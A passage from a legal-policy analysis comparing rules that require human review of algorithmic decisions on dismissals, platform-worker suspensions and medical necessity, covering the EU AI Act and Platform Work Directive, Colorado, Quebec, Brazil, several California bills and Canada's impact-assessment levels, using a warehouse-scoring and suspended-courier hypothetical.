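Having a supervisor make the decision would not make the warehouse score preparatory under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a human to be involved, and software that produces a specific recommendation about a case is not merely preparatory. Splitting the product into a harmless module that compiles logs and another that scores them would not exempt it either, because the Commission would assess the two together.

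A system that profiles people, as the warehouse software does, is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four exemptions. Without this rule, the provider could delete the words "recommend dismissal" and sell the score as background information. The score alone would probably influence the supervisor almost as much as the recommendation.

Under the same rule, AI tools that employers use to check their own reviewers can also be high-risk. The draft guidelines give the example of software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters who made them, which is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. An AI tool that flagged supervisors who approve every decision within five seconds would probably be high-risk too, and would need its own human overseer. An employer could avoid this by simply counting approvals and timing reviews, which would be enough to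 find the worst cases.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. SB 833 also relied on self-classification, but under the AI Act a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request.

An employer can take on the provider's duties by using a product for something its maker did not intend. For example, an employer that buys a program that only compiles attendance reports, then sets it up to select people for dismissal, has changed the program's intended purpose and must meet Article 14 itself. The same could happen if a manager gives scanner logs to a general-purpose chatbot and asks whom to dismiss, but only if the chatbot's provider has clearly ruled out such uses. If the provider instead markets the chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat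 the chatbot as high-risk.

### Start dates, guidelines and standards

The duties on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used in employment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

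The postponement does not cover Article 86, so on paper the article has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply to employment software until December 2027. Until then, an employer could argue that there is no high-risk system for it to explain.

If a company first sells its warehouse program in November 2027, before the deadline, the high-risk rules do not apply unless the program's design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so copies sold in 2029 could also be exempt. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone. Companies that keep retraining their models may find the exemption hard to keep, though it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August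 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The July amendment also weakened the act's general duty on AI literacy, which covers staff who work with any AI system. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but for employment software only the weaker duty is in force until December 2027.

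Official guidance is also late. The act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* by Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The guidelines will not bind courts, but in its briefing *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects them to be the best indication so far of how regulators will classify systems.

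These guidelines deal only with classification, so they will not explain what good oversight looks like. The amended act requires the Commission to write separate guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, but sets no deadline for them.

A technical standard could matter more. If a provider follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU has recognized for this purpose, regulators presume that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Delay in preparing standards is one of the main reasons given in the July amendment for postponing the high-risk duties. Without a recognized standard, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means.

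### Can a designer keep an overseer alert?

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, in a rule about product design. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, and why a duty to enable awareness of it is difficult to enforce.

The division is a problem because the provider usually does not meet the supervisor. The provider can design the screen, but it does not know whether the supervisor is reviewing his fortieth case of the day or whether his manager complains each time he rejects a recommendation. The employer knows these things but probably cannot change the screen. If the supervisor approves a bad score, the provider can point to its warning and the employer to its training course, and both may have met their duties.

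Enforcement is difficult because an inspector cannot observe whether a human overseer is aware of automation bias. She can check that a warning appears, but not whether the overseer still notices it after 300 cases. An overseer who knows about the bias may still fail to resist it, and whether awareness helps is a question for experiments rather than legal texts. In a single case, an inspector would also struggle to tell bias from laziness or an honest mistake.

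Another objection is that an alert person may still judge badly. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports one practitioner's view that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. If the warehouse software predicts that an employee should have picked 900 items and does not show why, even a careful supervisor may not be able to tell whether that number is fair.

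Article 14 requires designers to enable awareness, not to guarantee vigilance, and oversight is one safeguard alongside rules on data, accuracy and risk management. A defender of the article could say this in reply to the critics, but it largely concedes their point, since both companies could comply while nobody pays attention.

The better reply is that design affects how people behave, and an inspector can check some of the results. A provider could make supervisors record their own view before they see the recommendation, or give a reason for approving as well as for rejecting. It could also let the employer plant 20 false recommendations among the 400 and count how many the supervisor catches. If he approves 18 of them, the employer knows its oversight isn't working, regardless of what is in the training records.

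Article 14 does not expressly require such a test. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonized standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, which could give regulators a firmer basis for expecting one. That seems worth doing while the standard is still unfinished. Such a reference would help less with the supervisor's workload, because the standard is written mainly for providers, and the employer decides how many cases the supervisor gets.

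## Dismissal reserved to a human: the EU Platform Work Directive

The AI Act requires an employer to appoint somebody who could stop a bad dismissal, but it does not require a person to make the decision to dismiss. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further for people who get their work through apps. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or end a worker's account, and it lets the worker ask for a review afterwards.

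To count as a digital labor platform under the directive, a business must provide a service at least partly online, at a customer's request, and organize paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service. It must also use automated systems to monitor people or to make or support decisions about them. Food delivery and ride-hailing apps clearly fit this definition, and a website that sells translations can too. The warehouse company almost certainly does not, because its customers order goods rather than a person's labor. Haász (2026) cites a European Commission figure of about 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU.

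### Overseeing the software

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee how individual decisions taken or supported by software affect people. Platforms must also evaluate those effects with workers' representatives at least every two years.

Such an evaluation can reveal patterns that no single complaint would. Suppose 3% of a platform's couriers lose their accounts in a year, but 9% do in a district of tower blocks where phones often report the wrong location. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed somebody's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or ceasing to use it.

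The platform must have enough staff for this work, with the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The AI Act requires competent overseers but does not give them this protection. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who assert their rights under the act. That ban would not obviously cover a reviewer who rejects a score.

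The protection is useful because a reviewer who restores many accounts may annoy her managers. It probably helps less if she has a target of 20 cases an hour, because she then has only three minutes for each case, even though nobody punishes her for a particular override.

### When has a human taken the decision?

Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment". The rule applies regardless of how much the platform relied on software. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

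The directive does not define what a person must do to "take" a decision. If an employee clicks "suspend" on 60 recommendations in five minutes, the platform could argue that she took the decisions, because no courier was suspended until she clicked. A courier could reply that the directive distinguishes systems that take decisions from systems that support them, and that this distinction would mean little if clicking on unread recommendations could move a system from the first group to the second. The courier's argument seems better, but the rule is too new for the Court of Justice to have settled the point.

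The Directive's requirements for competence, training and authority apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the systems and to the contact person who explains decisions to workers, but not expressly to the person who decides on a suspension. A platform could employ experts for the evaluation held every two years and leave suspensions to call center staff following a script.

Requiring a human to decide suspensions is much more practical than requiring one to approve every pump adjustment. If software flags 60 accounts a day and each takes 15 minutes to examine, the reviews take 105 hours a week, or about three full-time employees. Emergencies are harder, because if somebody seems to be using a stolen account at midnight, the platform needs a person on duty to lock it. A large company can afford that, but night cover could be expensive for a platform with 200 couriers.

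Some harmful decisions may remain automatic. Article 10(5) does not list a refusal to pay for completed work, so software could probably refuse a small payment automatically. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who gradually become less visible in customers' search rankings and have no single decision to challenge. A change that cut a freelancer's work from 30 hours a week to three might count as equivalent detriment, but the freelancer would first have to show that the platform caused the loss.

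### A suspended courier

Suppose a self-employed courier delivers food in a district of tower blocks, in a country that has written the directive into its law. The platform's software reports that she marked six orders as delivered while more than 200 meters from the customers. An employee reads the report and suspends her account on Monday 1 March 2027.

By the courier's first working day, the platform had to tell her what it monitors, which main factors affect its decisions and how much weight they have, and what the grounds for suspension are.

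The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can also ask for an oral or written explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person. She can tell him that all six customers got their food and that the buildings interfere with her phone. He must have the competence and authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but he may not have the authority to reverse it.

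On Friday 5 March she asks for a review. A representative could request it for her if national law allows. The platform then has two weeks, until 19 March, to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A reply that only mentions suspicious activity should fail this test, but one that gives six specific times and distances would probably pass, even if the distances were wrong.

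Article 11, which contains these rights, is titled "Human review", but the word "human" appears nowhere else in it. It requires the platform to review the decision and reply, and a platform might try to have a chatbot do both. The title is a good argument against that. So is Article 10(5), since keeping an account closed is arguably a fresh decision to suspend it, which a human must take. Article 11 also does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who suspended the worker.

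If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision" at the latest. Read literally, that deadline is 15 March, two weeks after the suspension and four days before the platform has to answer her. A platform that replies on the last day allowed could already be late with the correction.

The condition that the decision must infringe her rights may be harder for her to meet. A mistaken suspension does not necessarily infringe a right, particularly if her contract lets the platform suspend accounts on suspicion, so the platform might admit that the locations were wrong and still deny that it owed her a correction. She could point to her right to accurate data under the GDPR, or argue that no human really took the decision.

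Meanwhile she cannot work, because the directive does not require the platform to reopen her account during the review. If she normally earns €450 a week, she will have lost about €1,150 by 19 March. The platform must offer compensation if it cannot correct an infringement, and Article 18 separately requires member states to provide a right to redress. She would have a reasonable claim to the lost income if she could prove the infringement, and a court can order the platform to disclose its records, including confidential ones.

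The platform may not end her contract because she used these rights. If she presents facts that suggest it did, the platform normally has to prove that it had another reason.

Some self-employed people have no right to this review, because Article 11 excludes "business users". Another EU regulation defines these, roughly, as professionals who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A plumber who finds customers through an app may well be one. That regulation provides for complaint procedures and disclosure of ranking criteria, as Wang notes. Only a human may decide to suspend the plumber, since the exclusion does not affect Article 10. The courier is less likely to be a business user if the app sells the delivery and sets its price, but platforms have an incentive to argue that the courier is one.

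### Compared with SB 947

| Question | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | People who work through platforms, employed or self-employed | Employees, in any industry |
| When does it require a human? | For every suspension or termination | When the employer relies primarily on software for discipline or dismissal |
| What must the human do? | Take the decision | Corroborate it |
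| What does the worker learn? | The reasons, in writing | That the employer relied primarily on software and a human corroborated the output |
| What data can the worker get? | Portable data from her work, including ratings | A description of her data |
| Can she demand a second look? | Yes, with a reply within two weeks, unless she is a business user | No |
| What happens after a wrong decision? | Correction or compensation if it infringed her rights | No express right to reinstatement or back pay |
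| What is the maximum fine? | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, if higher, for breaches of Articles 7 to 11 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 is stricter than the directive about evidence. Under the directive, a platform employee who reads the file and suspends the courier on a hunch has taken a decision. A California employer that relies primarily on a score needs supporting evidence, but that evidence can come from the data behind the score. A California manager could check the courier's location records, find the same six wrong distances and treat the score as corroborated. The directive gives the courier a better chance to correct the mistake because it lets her tell somebody about the buildings.

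A survey of platform workers in Texas by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch suggests that human review could help many people. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These are workers' own accounts from one American state, so the share of mistaken suspensions in Europe could be quite different.

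### Why each law leaves out the other's workers

The directive covers the self-employed because part of it is a data protection law. The European Parliament and Council based it on two powers in the EU treaties. One concerns working conditions and therefore applies to workers in an employment relationship. The other concerns personal data and applies to any individual. The chapter on algorithmic management mostly applies to the broader group, although its health and safety article protects only employees.

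As a result, the courier can demand reasons on the day of her suspension without first proving that she is an employee. Employee status would give her further rights, including whatever protection against dismissal national law gives employees. The directive requires national law to presume that she is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

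California's Legislature had no comparable need to rely on data protection law, and SB 947 covered contractors until the August amendments.

Leaving out ordinary employees was also a choice, because the EU's power to legislate on personal data could support similar rules for a warehouse. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) notes that platforms were the first to use algorithmic management widely, but conventional employers have since adopted it too. The resolution also reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers in the EU.

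### Who met the deadline

Four countries reportedly met the deadline of 2 December 2026, although Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before, leaving out Lithuania. Among the other countries, Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements.

Eight governments, including those of Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. France was still drafting its law, and its labor minister had said the law would be late. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Article 26 forbids governments to use the directive to justify reducing the general level of protection.

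Most EU countries are late to implement the directive. Because a directive binds member states, couriers in those countries generally cannot enforce Article 10(5) directly against a private platform. They can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for damages, but both are slow. They can still use the GDPR, under which the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated driver suspensions.

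The European Commission can take governments that are late in implementing a directive to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a €34 million fine on Germany in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

### Human review in national law

Germany has not yet passed a law to implement the directive, but its existing employment law contains a human check on dismissals. An employer must give notice on paper with a handwritten signature, so locking an employee out of an app does not end her contract. If the workplace has a works council, which employees elect, the employer must tell it the reasons before dismissing anyone. The council normally has a week to respond, or three days if the dismissal is to take effect immediately. It usually cannot veto the dismissal, but the dismissal is void if the employer did not consult it.

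A manager can sign a dismissal without reviewing the decision, just as he can click to approve it. Involving the works council comes closer to human review, because people outside management learn the reasons before the employee loses her job. However, these safeguards don't protect a genuinely self-employed courier, and subcontracting can make them less useful to an employed one. If a platform locks out a courier who works for a subcontractor, the subcontractor may still employ him but have no deliveries for him. His works council, if he has one, may then have no dismissal to consider.

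The directive would help him, since Article 3 requires the same protection for people who work for a platform through an intermediary. Only a person could decide to lock his account, and he would be entitled to reasons and a review. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, has called for a draft law and suggested that food delivery platforms should have to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labor.

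A national law can also be clearer than Article 11. It could require a reviewer who did not make the original decision, keep the account open unless there is evidence of danger or fraud, and start the two-week correction period when the reviewer finds a mistake. A government that only copies the directive's wording will leave these questions to the courts.

### Extending the rules to all workers

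In December 2025, Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission to act on algorithmic management for all workers. Parliament wants humans to decide on renewing or ending employment contracts and on changes to pay, according to the summary in Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Including pay changes would go further than Article 10(5), which covers a pay cut only if it is as harmful as a suspension.

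Sources disagree on whether Parliament asked for binding law. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the resolution as a call for a directive. But *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the European People's Party, a center-right group, led resistance to an explicit request for legislation, and that members took the request out. Andrzej Buła, who drafted the report, belongs to that party.

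The Commission replied on 10 March 2026 that it would consider "targeted complementary measures" where current law had gaps, but it did not commit to particular rules. It also restated its general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, though only after consulting unions and employers. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), a parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

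The Commission then included algorithmic management in its plans for a Quality Jobs Act, a wider proposal on working conditions. A second consultation round ran from July to 28 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, gives 15 December as the proposal's date. Leaked drafts, which could change before publication, would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess or monitor their mental abilities, with possible exceptions. Governments would also have to ensure that employers use algorithmic management proportionately, a much vaguer duty than a rule requiring a human to decide on dismissals.

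Unions want binding rules. A European Trade Union Confederation statement, published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, describes reports of unfair automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work. Employers say the law is already comprehensive. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025) cites the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labor law, and urges Parliament to reject the legislative annex to its report.

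The employers have a point about dismissal, because many member states already require an employer to justify a dismissal. A new rule would add less for the warehouse employee there than the directive does for a self-employed courier. The employers' argument is weaker for the decisions that come before a dismissal. If the score leads only to fewer shifts for the warehouse employee, and a supervisor took a real part in that decision, she may have no right under the GDPR to have it reconsidered. The AI Act would not give her one either.

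Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, add that some management software falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI, and that a system can comply with data protection law while setting unreasonable targets. They want all workers to have an enforceable right to independent human review. Requiring the reviewer to be independent would improve on the Platform Work Directive, but a reviewer who can only check whether the software applied a target correctly could not help a worker whose target was unreasonable. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore also want unions to bargain over how employers design and introduce these systems.

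## Appeals, professional decisions and graded duties: other US states, Canada, Brazil and South Korea

From 1 January 2027, an employee in Colorado will be able to ask for a human review if software materially influenced her employer's decision to dismiss her. She will not need to work through an app, which the Platform Work Directive requires, or to show that no person took a real part in the decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

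### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and replaced it before it applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay its start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

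Suppose the warehouse company dismisses the employee in Colorado on 1 March 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the company has until 31 March to give her a plain description of the software's role. She can ask for the personal data the software used and have factual errors corrected, so she could point out that the scanner was disconnected during the two blank shifts. She can also ask a person to reconsider the dismissal.

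The act excludes tools used only to summarize, organize or present information for a person to review. That exclusion might cover a screen that lists items scanned per shift, but it should not cover a score with a recommendation to dismiss, since the score does more than present the records.

The employer must provide the review only if it is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The 2024 act had required human review of an appeal where it was technically feasible, which it nearly always is. It would be hard to call a 20-minute review of one dismissal unreasonable. But a company that used software to reject 900 job applicants would need 300 hours if all of them asked for a review of that length, and it would probably argue that the law does not require this.

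The draft rules that Colorado's attorney general filed on 11 August emphasize the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override the outcome, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). They also specify who is qualified to review and what records the employer must keep, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). SB 947 requires neither independence nor records. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October, and the final rules may differ.

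The draft also proposes standards for when software "materially influences" a decision, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). That phrase sets a threshold, as "relied primarily" does in SB 947. Colorado requires an official to explain the new law, while California's act leaves its threshold to the courts. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act, so the employee cannot sue if the employer ignores her request.

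An appeal can give a reviewer information that corroboration may miss, such as the week the employee spent training a colleague. However, the appeal comes after she has lost her job, and only if she asks for it. If 40 of the company's 400 dismissals in a year were wrong and a quarter of those 40 people appealed, a reviewer would see ten of the mistakes. With corroboration, somebody would look at all 400 dismissals, provided the employer relied primarily on the score each time. A reviewer on appeal can also apparently confirm a dismissal without finding any support for the score.

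### A person in Quebec, a review in Brazil

Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act has applied since September 2023. A company that makes a decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the information it used and the main factors behind the decision. The company must also give the person an opportunity to present observations to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision".

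Quebec law therefore guarantees that she can address a person who could change the outcome. The section does not expressly require that person to reconsider the decision, reply to her or give reasons. If a staff member read her message but neither acted nor replied, that would defeat the section's purpose, but she would have to argue from that purpose rather than from the wording. Like Article 22, the section stops applying once a supervisor takes a real part in the decision.

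Quebec's privacy regulator can impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, on a company that does not give notice or does not let the person present observations.

Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions but does not require a person to carry it out. Article 20 covers decisions made solely by automated processing that affect people's interests, including decisions that profile them as workers or borrowers. The version Congress passed in 2018 gave them a review "by a natural person", but President Michel Temer removed those words by decree that December, before the law had taken effect.

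In 2019 Brazil's Congress tried to restore the requirement that a natural person do the review, under regulations that would take account of a company's size and how much data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision on the ground that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress did not override the veto. People in Brazil still have a right to a review, but a company may use another automated system to carry it out.

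### What a machine's review is worth

If the warehouse company were in Brazil and reviewed the dismissal by running the same program on the same scanner logs, the employee would get the same score and the same dismissal. Such a review would be almost worthless, and a regulator could fairly question whether it counts as a review.

An automated review is more useful if the data or the program changes first. Brazilian law separately lets people correct incomplete or inaccurate data. The employee could have the two blank shifts marked as missing data and then request a review. The program would calculate a new average, which might be above the threshold, and the company could reinstate her without anyone having read her file. A second, differently designed program could also check for disconnected scanners across all 2,000 workers in minutes, and might be more reliable than a tired clerk.

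The week she spent training a colleague is a harder case, because correcting the scan counts will not help if the program has no field for training. A company could use a current language model to compare her explanation with her manager's messages, and the model would probably do this well. But the company would have to give the model both access to those messages and authority to reverse a dismissal, because without either one it could only send her a sympathetic refusal.

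Even if a machine reviewer is very accurate, nobody at the company has to answer personally for the result or use any discretion. The company can use a model to decide whether eleven good years outweigh one bad month, but it has then set its policy in advance through the instructions it gave the model.

The employee also needs to know what to contest. On request, a Brazilian company must explain the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, though such an audit would not necessarily find a broken scanner. SB 947 is stricter than Brazil's law in one respect, because it requires a human to do the corroborating.

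### Doctors and insurers: SB 1120

California took a different approach to health insurance with SB 1120, which Newsom signed in September 2024 and which has applied since January 2025. The law bars insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary and requires a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to make that decision (BenefitsPRO, 2024).

Suppose a hospital doctor requests ten days of inpatient rehabilitation for a stroke patient, and the insurer's software predicts from similar patients that five will be enough. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" the care on grounds of medical necessity. A professional competent in the clinical issues must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The statute also forbids the software to base its own determination solely on group data, so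 a prediction drawn only from other stroke patients would break the law even if it were used only as advice.

The statute's list of forbidden acts does not include approving care, so insurers can argue that software may grant the ten days by itself. However, another sentence of the statute reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a professional. Letting software approve care but not deny it makes sense for patients, because they rarely need protection from approvals.

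Unlike SB 947, this rule applies however little the insurer relied on software, which avoids disputes over what "primarily" means. It also requires, as SB 947 does not, a qualified reviewer who considers the patient's own circumstances and not just the data behind the output. A doctor who signs carelessly also risks losing a license, a risk the unlicensed warehouse supervisor does not face.

SB 1120 does not set a minimum time for the decision, so a doctor can sign a denial as fast as a supervisor can click "approve". Journalists alleged that this happened in claims reviews at the insurer Cigna. The doctor may also work for the insurer. California's older system of independent medical review partly compensates for this by letting a patient take a denial to doctors outside the company.

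This approach is hard to copy for dismissals. A state can reserve medical decisions for doctors because they have qualifications, shared standards and boards that discipline them. No comparable profession exists for deciding who should be fired from a warehouse.

### AB 1979 and the ability to disagree

On 30 September 2026, the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed Assemblymember Mia Bonta's AB 1979, a law on AI in clinical care. It is now Chapter 854 of the 2026 statutes, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) contains two main rules.

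One rule prohibits hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person. They also may not use AI to instruct unlicensed staff in such a function, so a clinic could not have software talk a receptionist through changing a patient's insulin dose. For doctors, much of this was already law. Only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in California (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026).

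The other rule covers software used to advise on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when such software informs a patient's care.

If hospital software recommends discharging 400 patients and the doctor agrees each time without opening a chart, the hospital has arguably complied because the doctor could have disagreed, although she may have broken her own professional duties. The rule applies more clearly to a hospital that prevents doctors from disagreeing, for example by requiring an administrator's permission to keep a patient another night.

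Cases in between will be harder. Suppose a doctor may reject any recommendation but must fill in a 15-minute form each time. If she disagrees about eight patients in a shift, the forms take her two hours, and she may start to agree more often. AB 1979 does not specify whether a hospital that knows this has taken reasonable steps.

The stricter April version prohibited any clinical decision based solely on the software's output and required a professional to exercise judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it, according to an earlier analysis by the Medical Board of California. Later drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) gradually softened these requirements. "Exercises" became "retains the ability to exercise", "ensure" became "take reasonable steps to ensure", and then the ban on decisions based solely on the output was removed. By July the bill no longer required anyone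 to review and approve decisions.

The amendments also made enforcement milder. Earlier versions placed the duties among the rules for licensed health facilities, where a violation is generally a crime, but a later amendment moved them out. Under the signed text, the medical boards deal with violations by physicians, and the licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practicing without a license. The act itself sets no penalty for a hospital that merely makes it hard for doctors to disagree, so other regulators would have to use their existing powers.

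The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes AB 1979 as requiring licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers. That is roughly true of functions the law already reserves to them, but it overstates the duty for software that only advises. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) describes the bill more accurately, as ensuring that providers "can use" their own judgment.

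In the statement that the Medical Board of California reproduces, Bonta cited a 2023 study in which advice from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%, even though they were free to disagree with it. She did not claim that human judgment was enough, and the study supports the April draft, or testing the software, better than it supports the law that Newsom signed.

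### The two health care bills that Newsom vetoed

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 and SB 903 on the same day. Both would have regulated what happens around the professional's decision in more detail.

The April version of AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, would have required health facilities to tell staff that they could override AI software if they judged this appropriate for the patient, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). Capitol Weekly reported that the bill would also have barred employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding an AI system within their scope of practice. If a patient was harmed after an AI recommendation, the developer could not have avoided liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it.

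Hospitals, physicians' groups and health plans argued that this gave workers authority to override software "without review or supervision", in the words of a letter that the California Hospital Association published. That objection would be fair if the bill protected careless overrides, because a nurse who ignores a correct allergy warning should not be immune from discipline just because the warning came from a computer. But the word "solely" would arguably have left the hospital free to discipline her for poor care.

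Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to settle questions of clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that his message did not discuss the rule on liability. The objection is reasonable, though it concerns who should judge such disputes more than whether health workers need protection. A later bill could give clinical questions to a licensing board and leave only retaliation claims to the Labor Commissioner.

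Without AB 2575, a doctor in California has a protected ability to disagree, but no specific protection if her employer objects to how often she does so. The Platform Work Directive gives that protection to the staff who oversee a platform's systems.

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 was a prior-approval bill for psychotherapy. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) would have prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions, producing diagnoses, detecting emotions or screening people for therapy without "review and approval by a licensed professional". The Senate passed the bill 40 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

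SB 903 would have had the same problem as SB 833. If a therapy chatbot sent 60 replies in half an hour, a therapist would have had to approve one every 30 seconds, so the chatbot would have saved the therapist little or no time. The bill would have exempted chatbots that federal regulators had approved or cleared for that use, if they also met federal privacy rules. It would also have let software give people a standard questionnaire, add up the answers and send the score to a professional, but not tell someone that the score meant they needed help urgently.

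According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad, and singled out the requirement to directly approve routine screening determinations. That criticism is fair where a delay does harm, since someone who screens as high-risk at midnight should not have to wait until a therapist starts work. However, the bill did allow software to suggest seeing a professional if the person openly expressed serious concerns.

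SB 903's protection for therapists deserves copying. Under the bill, a therapist could not have been disciplined for a violation that came solely from a feature outside her control in a tool her employer required her to use. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. Without such a clause, an organization can buy a system that leaves no room for judgment and then blame the professional who used it.

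### Canada grades the duty before anyone uses the system

The test under SB 947 is how much an employer relied on software in a decision it has already made. Before a system goes into use, Canada's federal government instead assesses how much harm its decisions could do. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of about 100 questions, and to publish the result. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

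Suppose the warehouse employee lived in Canada and applied for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. Someone dismissed for misconduct can lose the right to regular benefits, so the government has to decide why her employer dismissed her. The table shows a separate hypothetical system for each step.

| Level | Expected impact | What the system might decide about her claim | Who may decide |
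|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief | Whether her form is complete | Software alone |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Whether to hold back one week's payment while it checks her earnings | Software alone |
| III | High; difficult to reverse | Whether she committed misconduct and gets nothing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | Probably nothing in a benefits claim; deportation is a better example | A person makes the final decision |

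At C$500 a week for 30 weeks, a refusal at level III would cost her C$15,000, and she could lose her home before an appeal succeeded, so it is sensible to require a human decision there. For the missing page at level I, a human decision would mostly delay her payment.

The scoring has a weakness, however. A raw score above 50% normally puts a system at level III. The department also scores its measures to reduce risk, such as testing data, keeping an audit trail and letting staff override the system. If those measures earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. A misconduct system with a raw score of 55% would then fall to level II, where the software may refuse claims by itself.

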